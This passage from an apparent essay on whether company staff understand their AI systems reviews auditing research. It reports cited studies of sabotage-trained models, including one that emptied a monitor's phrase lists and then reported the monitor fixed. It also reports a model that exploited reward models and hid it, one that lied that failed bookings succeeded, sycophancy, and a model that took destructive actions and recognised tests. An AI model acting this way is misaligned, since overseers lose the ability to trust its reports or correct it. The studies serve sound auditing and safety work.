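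*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), the version that Critch and Russell cite, contains a different experiment on 52 data sets. The experiment made models steadily more complex by adding questions to decision trees or terms to formulas. In all 52 cases the error fell at first and then levelled off, after which extra complexity mostly added bad models to the collection. This is decent evidence that people often make models more complex than they need to be. But the experiment compares small trees with bigger trees and short formulas with longer ones, so it can't show what a company would lose by giving up a large neural network.

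The most useful result for an auditor may be that if five standard algorithms do about equally well on a company's data, an accurate simple model probably exists and is worth searching for. Running them takes much less computing than measuring the Rashomon ratio. An auditor could run this test without help from staff who understand the existing system, and then ask the managers why they hadn't tried it.

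### Where simple models are likely to fall short

Loans and arrests are favourable cases for simpler models because nobody can predict them very well. Whether someone repays a loan depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as losing a job or falling ill. Rudin and colleagues argue that this randomness pushes analysts towards simpler models. A complex model can fit past cases very closely, but it does so partly by learning accidents that won't recur, so it predicts new cases less well. The analyst notices this and tries something simpler. A larger share of simple models than of complex ones come close to the best, and these probably include some even simpler models.

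The opposite case is an outcome that follows from a complicated rule with no randomness, such as whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Few models predict such an outcome accurately, and the simple ones may all fail. A trained black box is also a complicated rule of this kind, since its inputs normally determine its output exactly. That is why a short formula can predict defaults as well as a neural network and still imitate the network badly. It also explains how Rudin can be optimistic about building simple models and so pessimistic about explaining complex ones.

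Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables, where each row is a person or thing and each column means something, such as age or missed payments. Images and text are different. A single pixel, for example, means almost nothing. Rudin describes networks that classify a photograph of a bird by comparing its parts with parts of earlier photographs, such as its head with the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from, and a person can see which comparisons decided the answer, although the network still learns for itself what counts as similar.

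None of these experiments involves a large language model. Nobody has a short list of rules that can write a decent email, and researchers who want to understand such models mostly try to interpret the networks themselves. The file-sharing service is a much better candidate for simple rules, because it uses a table of facts about each recipient to predict something noisy, whether that person will sign up. A social media feed falls between the two, since it uses both tabular data (such as how often someone has replied to an author) and the content of posts.

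Most of the favourable evidence also comes from one group of researchers, who develop interpretable algorithms and want them to succeed. Rudin complains that researchers often tune their own methods carefully and their rivals' methods badly. Her group could make the same mistake in favour of interpretable models, though outsiders chose the data set for FICO's competition, believing that interpretable models would do badly on it.

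The Rashomon effect also makes decisions harder to explain. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much worse each model got. Scrambling an outside estimate of the borrower's risk raised the loss by 18% for boosted trees but only 1% for the two-layer additive model. Scrambling the share of available credit a person was using raised it by 23% for logistic regression and hardly at all for the additive model. A bank could switch between these models without changing its overall accuracy, but its reasons for rejecting people would change. So staff who can read a model know why it rejects people, but they shouldn't assume those reasons explain why people default.

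Managers can be held responsible for which model they choose, because new programs can list every nearly optimal model of a simple kind, often within minutes. One program found the 1,365 best small decision trees for a set of COMPAS data. If such a list included a fairer model, a company that had the list could no longer say it needed an unfair one for accuracy.

### When people see the formula

Suppose a company does build a simple model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether that helps the people who use it. They recruited 3,800 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to estimate the prices of flats in New York with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model was

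price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant

Some people saw this formula, and others saw only its estimates. Two more groups got a version with eight variables, one with the formula and one without. Every group saw the same estimates for all but one of the test flats, so any difference in how people behaved had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, each person practised on ten flats and then worked through 12 more. For each of the 12, they guessed the model's estimate, saw it, and then gave their own. People who saw the two-variable formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's estimates, so by this test they understood the model. But they didn't follow its good estimates any more closely than people with the eight-variable black box did, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

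The last flat was a trap, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Three more experiments, each with new participants, looked into why:

| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Did people who saw the formula correct the bad estimate less? |
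|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Nothing yet | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Cut prices to a tenth, nearer the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before showing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warned some people that the flat was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

This probably happened because people were too busy with the numbers in the formula to look properly at the flat. A warning fixed this, and making up their own minds first may have helped too. A company where staff review a model's decisions one by one could easily copy both.

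These results count against the idea that readable models automatically make people better at catching errors. They are less of a problem for Critch and Russell, because the participants were members of the public earning between $1 and $2.50, and they were judging single estimates, not examining the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were more like auditors. They knew which flats would fool the model because they had read the formula and noticed how much it added for each bathroom. They say this would have been harder with a black box. An engineer with a week to study the formula could presumably have done the same.

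### What data scientists make of the charts

Engineers don't always do better. In the 2020 study *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model learned to associate being 38 strongly with a high income.

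Each data scientist used one of two tools. One showed an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate score for each variable, so a person can see the effect of age, for example, as a single curve. The other, SHAP, assigns each input a share of the credit for a black box's prediction. The two underlying models were almost equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4%, which is further evidence for Rudin's claim about performance.

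The data scientists found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age 38. One who had the interpretable model saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The group rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for use as everyone else did. Overall, roughly two thirds rated its readiness highly. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately say what the scores meant, and about half didn't understand them at all.

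People who used the interpretable model read the charts more accurately, found the work less tiring, and lost more confidence in the model when the charts were nonsense. People with more experience of machine learning were also less willing to deploy the model. The survey took about 44 minutes and concerned somebody else's model, so a company's own engineers, who may work on one system for years, should do better, but they may also be under pressure to launch it.

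For an auditor who relies on interviews, these people's confidence is more worrying than their ignorance, because many of them could have explained the model fluently but wrongly. Critch and Russell's argument depends on staff understanding the company's systems, and an interpretable system makes that understanding possible but doesn't guarantee it.

An auditor could check whether engineers understand a system by using the test from the flat-price experiments. The auditor would pick 20 past cases, hide the system's decisions, and ask the engineers responsible to write down what they think it decided. Engineers who do no better than colleagues from another department don't understand the system, even if they say in interviews that they do. The people who saw the two-variable formula would have passed this test and still missed the problem with the bathrooms, so the auditor should include some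 cases that the system got badly wrong and ask the engineers whether they would have overruled it.

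## Whether staff can understand large models and the work they do

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A company that relies on one can't simply replace it with a short formula, but its staff can try to understand it by studying the numbers inside it while it runs, or by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

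### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers, each of which changes the numbers. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation. An activation with 5,000 numbers represents a point in a space with 5,000 dimensions, and many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space.

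Suppose a shop lets a language model decide on refund requests, and its staff suspect that the model is more generous to angry customers. They could investigate like this:

1. They write a few hundred pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair make the same case, but one is calm and the other is angry.
2. They run all the requests through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. They subtract one average from the other: anger direction = average activation for angry requests − average activation for calm requests.
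4. They check whether new angry requests also produce activations further along this direction than calm ones do.
5. They give the model calm requests and add the direction while it works: new activation = old activation + strength × anger direction.

If the model grants refunds that it refused before, and adding a random direction of the same length makes no difference, then anger probably affects its decisions. The fourth step alone couldn't show this, because the model might represent anger only to write a more soothing reply.

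Staff can run this test only on a concept they already suspect. To find others, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a great many activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

activation ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

Another AI model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a label for it, such as "threats to leave a bad review". An engineer who reads the labels of the features active during refund decisions might notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

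These methods can all mislead. The label is only a guess. The angry requests may be longer than the calm ones, so the "anger" direction may partly stand for length. Adding a direction may push the model into a state that no customer's message would produce. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of language models with hidden faults, and used this kind of steering to make models more honest. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

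### Reading what a model writes

Written reasoning is much easier to use, and sometimes it is all the evidence staff need. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude to damage the company's own work. In one test, a message that seemed to come from an employee ordered a model to release another AI system without authorisation. The model correctly refused, and an outcome audit would have recorded only that. But its written reasoning mentioned an "actual hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic, and noted that refusing might win it more freedom to do so later.

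However, written reasoning is more text from the same network, not a log of its calculations, and it can leave out whatever determined the answer.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of odd behaviour by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changed. For example, Google's model Gemma answered that a line of code would pick a random number between 2 and 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30, so Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. In models that write out their reasoning, the same method found many behaviours whose cause a reader couldn't easily have predicted from that reasoning, and some where the reasoning was misleading.

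Each of these investigations cost about $1 to $2 and required only the ability to send messages to the model. Outsiders could do the same, much as they can send pairs of job applications to a hiring tool. So people can learn something about why a model behaves as it does, namely which part of the input made the difference, even if they don't understand how the network works internally.

### The search for a hidden objective

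In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden fault in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this. Four teams that didn't know the objective had three days to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

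The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, analysis of the training data and prompts designed to draw revealing answers from the model. They had access to both the parameters and the data, and the losing team had neither, so the result can't show which kind of access helped the winning teams succeed.

Unlike people, AI agents can play the same game more than once, and Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes agents that repeated the search many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, partly because agents tended to fixate on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and the system pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. One agent used an interpretability tool to guess that a model recommended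 bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

The 2025 game supports the rival view more than it supports Critch and Russell's. The winning teams found the fault within three days without help from anyone who already understood the model. They did need access, which a company's staff have by default and outside auditors usually have to negotiate.

### Tests on many models with planted faults

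One model is a small sample, so in 2026 several groups of researchers planted faults in dozens or hundreds of models. AuditBench contains 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. These are some of the results:

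| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answers, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text outside the chat format, with a helper AI | 58.0% |

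None of the three best methods involves looking inside the model. In one case, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. When the agent made the model write users' messages, it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies and found the favouritism.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the toughest training against confessing. Part of the problem was that the agent didn't always follow up on what the tools found. When a sparse autoencoder pointed to features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles, where an experienced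 engineer might have asked about programming.

Most of these tools may also measure the wrong thing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, each by a hidden rule that used at most four of them. A third of the models were also trained to state their real rule, a third to state a false one, and the rest were not trained to give an explanation. An AI agent then had to predict a model's decisions after seeing ten others. When a model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that examined the model's internals. When they were false or missing, tools that used gradients to score each fact's influence improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Most of the tools mainly detected what the facts were, not which ones decided the outcome.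 At the refund desk, such a tool would show that a customer was angry whether or not the anger affected the refund.

How easily a model's fault can be found also depends on how the model learned it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that a given quirk showed up about equally often whichever method they used. An activation oracle, an AI model that answers questions about another model's activations, then identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model. Quirks blended into a model's ordinary training were also often among the hardest to find. That is worrying because X-corp's system would have picked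 up its harmful strategy during ordinary training.

A later test suggests that many successful audits depend on the model stating what the auditors are looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about gender and race in models. Audits without access to the models' internals succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match).

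Karvonen and colleagues ran a test without planted faults. They first measured which edits to a prompt changed a model's behaviour, then asked AI agents to predict those results. Some agents could only read the conversation, while others could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in plain English. None of the tools improved the predictions, even though all three types had helped in earlier tests with planted faults. The tools' output often included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but the plain-English descriptions identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

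### What Anthropic saw inside Claude Mythos 5

Companies that develop large models usually publish a system card with each one, a report on how they tested it. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 contains a finding that only staff could have made. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and Anthropic concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them.

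Anyone with access to the model can check the claim about destructive actions by giving it tasks and counting how often it takes such actions, just as the outside company Gray Swan tested how easily hidden instructions could hijack it. But outsiders can't check the claim about awareness, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's parameters. They would want to know, for example, whether staff had suppressed the relevant internal activity and seen the model act differently. Without that evidence, the activity might show only that the model had registered that people would object, not that this affected what it did.

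Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 often recognised when it was being tested or reasoned about how its work would be graded, and that it did not always put this into words. People who rely on its written reasoning can therefore miss it. Outcome audits can also mislead, since a model that recognises a test could behave better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did. Staff who can detect this recognition in the activations can at least warn an auditor that good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

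### Two readings of the evidence on models

Treutlein and colleagues are fairly optimistic about what a developer's staff can find. They prepared five versions of Claude, three of them trained as saboteurs, and had an automated agent run about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who does similar work when Anthropic audits new models, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs.

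The agent's report had flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had noticed incriminating conversations with the other two, but these got lost when it averaged over thousands of others. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic would probably notice if a current model were openly sabotaging the company, but they stress that they hadn't taught the saboteurs to hide.

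Szablewski and colleagues are much more sceptical, at least about tools that look inside a model. They doubt that the tools' success on models with planted faults is good evidence that they will work on other models. Their best results also depended on comparing a model with a version that lacked the planted fault, and real models often have no such version.

These two positions are more compatible than they sound, because Bowman mostly read ordinary text, while the sceptics tested tools that read activations. Staff currently seem to learn more from carefully reading many conversations than from looking inside the model. That counts against Critch and Russell's demand for interpretable systems, but it supports their belief that an audit depends on people at the company, because a summary alone would have missed two out of three saboteurs.

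A test on faults that nobody planted could show how much inside access adds. After a release, a developer could collect 100 surprising behaviours that users had reported. One group of engineers would get the conversations and unlimited chat with the model, and another would also get its activations and training data. Each group would write down what causes each behaviour and what would stop it, and other staff would test the proposed fixes on new conversations. If the second group's fixes worked much more often, the optimists would be right that looking inside helps. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test and found no benefit, but they used AI agents instead of engineers, models far smaller than the leading ones, and tools that could read activations but not change them.

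### When AI does the company's work

Staff need to understand what a model has done as well as the model itself. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' tests, a message told a saboteur that a program for monitoring AI outputs kept crashing and asked it to fix this. The program searched for suspicious phrases. The saboteur emptied the lists of phrases, so the program could no longer detect them, and reported that the problem was fixed. The changes were a few lines of readable code, so staff could have seen what had happened without examining the saboteur's activations, but someone had to read the code.

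Facebook's engineers were in a similar position when they couldn't tell a court where the company kept its data. AI agents can make this kind of ignorance much more common, because they write code faster than people can read it.

Software companies normally rely on code review to prevent this. A programmer submits a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it takes effect, so at least two people should understand each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests, and their number grew to 3.1 times the level of early 2025. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to read. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed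 rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of changes that went in without a human reviewer rose about ninefold after early 2025, because a smaller share of changes was reviewed and the total volume more than tripled. About 11 of every 100 changes in early 2025 had no human reviewer. For every 100 changes made then, 310 were made later, and about 99 of those had no human reviewer.

Even so, the quality of the code didn't suddenly drop. Staff who submitted an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good for the company's customers, but it doesn't show that staff understood the changes.

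*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code and on a wider survey. AI handled minor problems for them, but it also gave them more to review, and tired reviewers sometimes skimmed changes or skipped them. Developers who used AI to review code didn't report less difficulty keeping up. Some companies no longer want humans to review code. The software company StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

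### How well programmers understand code that AI wrote

People come to understand code by writing it as well as by reviewing it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much of the understanding gained from writing code is lost when people use AI. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers two small programming tasks each, one with an AI chatbot and one without. The participants didn't know that their understanding would be tested afterwards. The researchers then planted errors in each person's two programs, and in a third program the person had never seen, and asked them to find the errors.

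| | Code they wrote alone | Code they wrote with AI | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

People who had used AI understood their code less well than if they had written it alone, but much better than a stranger's code. The chatbot cut the average writing time from about 25 minutes to 15, while the time spent looking for errors rose by only half a minute. Using AI seems worthwhile on these figures, but each task involved writing a single function, and several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger programs. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one called this "a problem for my future self."

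*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared programming with an agent and with a chatbot. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a simple web game, either with an agent that edited their files directly or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, which the students had to put together themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own programs, such as what a certain piece of code was for.

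The students with agents built better games in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. When everyone then had to add features without agents, those who had used them did only slightly better, and this small lead seemed to come from starting with a better program. They still preferred working with agents.

The most important result for auditors may be that more skilled students built better games with the chatbot but not with the agent. Beginners who used the agent built games as good as the experts' but understood their own less well. An auditor therefore can't infer from a well-made product that the people responsible for it know how it works.

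A company could respond by having AI explain the code as well as write it. An agent might produce in minutes the diagram that Facebook's engineers didn't have. But staff would have to judge whether the AI's explanation was right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested a simple version of this task by asking 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line that states what should be true at some point in a program, for example that a price is never negative. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Staff who made similar mistakes about an AI's explanation could repeat a false one to an auditor in good faith.

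Researchers disagree about how serious this is. The study of the company that doubled its output interprets its figures as evidence against a sudden fall in quality after long use of AI. Oertel and colleagues are more worried about what they call cognitive debt, the gap between what people understand about their software and what they need to understand for the next task. This gap can grow for years without visible trouble, then matter a great deal when an agent gets stuck or a regulator asks a question.

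A company could test this by planting faults, since counts of bug fixes include only the problems that somebody noticed. It could pick 40 systems that have been running for at least a year, half written mainly by people and half mainly by agents, make an offline copy of each, and plant a fault in the copy that would harm customers if the system were live. The engineers responsible would have a day to find the fault and explain whom it would hurt, and those who failed could try again with an AI agent's help. If they did about as well on both halves without help, the worry about cognitive debt would be exaggerated. If they could explain the agents' systems only with help, the company could still answer an auditor's questions, but the auditor would have to check the answers against the code. If they failed even with help, the company would be running systems that nobody there understood, even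 though anyone could read the code.

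## Whether staff concerns about optimisation lead to correction

Employees at the fictional X-corp complained that nobody could adequately check whether automated testing was good for users. They had no proof of harm, and management carried on with the testing. Whether managers should have listened anyway depends partly on how often a system that optimises for approval or attention harms people. Researchers have begun to measure this by training language models to please an audience.

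### What models learn from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. After each round of conversations, the training program made well-rated kinds of answer more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The model had already been through safety training, but it picked up harmful tactics within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users couldn't see the failure. They rated the model badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

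In another setting, users told the model about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them, and their profiles contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse than before training. The trained model would probably have done well in an A/B test too, since training raised average ratings.

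The obvious remedies were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, as up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. When the researchers had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking. Williams and colleagues think developers may have to inspect suspicious conversations from the same population that the model trained on, which outsiders normally can't do.

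In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, compete for an audience by writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, politicians and news stories. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained each model on the winners. After training, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the original model 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Across five kinds of harm, two models and two training methods, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

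In the two exceptions, Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under one training method and to 6.6% under the other. So someone who knows only that a company optimises for attention has good reason to suspect harm but can't be sure of it. A manager who says there is no evidence may be right, but the sensible response is to collect some.

All the users in these training runs were simulated, and some settings were deliberately unfavourable. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much closer to X-corp's business, the chatbots that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's staff improved them over 15 versions. Seven of the eight versions launched to the public raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

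Meta's staff considered training the chatbots directly on thumbs-ups but decided against it. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so a model trained on these ratings would learn to flatter. Real engagement had also fallen with version 12, even though a model that predicts user preferences chose that version's answers over the previous version's about 70% of the time. Staff concluded that they had optimised too heavily for the model's predictions, and later versions used thumbs-ups only to help select training examples.

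People at Meta noticed a flaw in a proxy and fixed it. But the flaw reduced engagement, so nobody had to choose between users and the business. It is much less clear whether they would have corrected a tactic that raised engagement but hurt people, because the A/B tests measured engagement.

### How much of the flattery comes from users

Some recent research suggests that training on people's preferences is not the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training. The models learned first from large amounts of text, then from examples of good answers, and then from preferences. Before preference training, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points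 on average.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where the user deserved agreement. However, on a site where ordinary users vote on chatbots' answers, the margin was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships.

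A fairly small preference can still have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the standard form of this training, which rewards the model for preferred answers while holding it close to its original behaviour. In theory, the best the model can do is:

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets how strongly training penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour. Suppose the model flatters the user in 20% of its answers to a question before training, and flattery earns one extra point of reward. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4, raising the rate of flattery to about 65%.

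Yang and colleagues' findings are compatible with the harm that Williams and colleagues found, because Yang and colleagues studied open models with published training data, whereas a company that trains on live ratings gets its signal from the people the model is trained to please. The findings make it harder for a company to blame its users, because its own staff choose the examples of good answers. They also suggest that an employee who worries about flattery shouldn't look only at the ratings.

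### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real version of the X-corp complaint arose at OpenAI in April 2025, and the company published an unusually frank account of it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with a mix of reward signals, which score answers for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them, and that the weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

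An update to the model GPT-4o included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, staff had four kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
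- Safety tests, which could block a launch, focused mostly on malicious users, though staff also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before its release said that it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process did not include a test for it. Nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Managers had to choose whether to trust the good numbers or what the company calls the "subjective flags" of its testers. They launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

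The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Users reported that it had praised a decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

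OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Problems with a model's personality or honesty would be grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. The company also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

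Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them. Outsiders could only take the company's word on whether testers now had more influence. OpenAI could make this easy to check by publishing, for each launch, how many testers objected and whether managers went ahead anyway.

### What the testers were missing

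Critch and Russell might say that the testers needed an explanation, such as evidence from inside the model that agreement now counted for more than accuracy. This is plausible, but OpenAI corrected the problem without one. A week after the launch, it had already removed the update but still had only an "early assessment" of the cause.

Staff could probably have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update by testing the old and new versions and comparing the scores. Public data sets for such tests already existed, and Georgetown Law lists two of them. Running one would have taken very little time and no insight into how the model worked. It might not have caught everything, since the models in Williams and colleagues' experiment passed standard tests while targeting vulnerable users. But the GPT-4o update flattered people so openly that users noticed within days.

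The testers who had spent hours talking to the model also lacked the authority to stop a launch. They could only give an opinion, while staff who ran the safety tests could block a release. Managers who overrule expert testers because the metrics look good defeat the purpose of hiring them to find problems the metrics don't capture. OpenAI has since promised to change the rule on who can stop a launch.

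Of these three, the missing explanation seems to have mattered least. A bad score on a sycophancy test might even have made up for the lack of authority, because managers were used to deciding by numbers. But one company's account of its own mistake can only prove so much, since OpenAI chose what to include and nobody outside the company has seen what the testers wrote.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

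Facebook's staff had specific concerns about optimisation. In late 2017, users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. The company quickly settled on a new measure for ranking its News Feed, called "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, as Metz reported for CNN after seeing internal documents. MSI gave points for each kind of interaction, such as one for a like and 30 for a substantial comment, and took into account how close the people were.

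Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for people's well-being. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he cited research suggesting that people benefited more from posts by friends and family than from posts by brands and publishers. MSI was therefore a proxy for well-being, and also a way to reverse the fall in activity. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* recounts that interactions did begin to pick up as a result.

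Posts that start furious arguments get a lot of comments. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive posts were going viral and that publishers had an incentive to make more of them. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which saw documents quoting the email, noted that BuzzFeed had its own interest in the matter because it depended on Facebook for readers. Facebook's researchers reached much the same conclusion as Peretti, finding that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism. They wrote that the change was making the feed "an angrier place".

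Staff also proposed fixes, including removing a boost that the ranking gave to posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. The company did this for posts on civic and health topics. According to a 2020 memo by the employee who presented the idea, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but wouldn't launch it if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions (MSI), the proxy that the change was meant to repair.

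Slashdot's *WSJ* summarises the newspaper's report and quotes its conclusion that Facebook "often lacks the will or the ability" to address the flaws it knows about. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that the company said the change was meant to improve people's experience by favouring posts that inspire interactions, and that it attributed partisan divisions to a longer history. The point about history is reasonable for society as a whole, and the memos can't show how much angrier the ranking made people. But the company's defence does little to explain why managers turned down a fix that their own researchers recommended.

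The public learned about this only because Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. She gave them to the newspaper, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. The report on the ranking change is now in the record of a December 2021 House of Representatives hearing.

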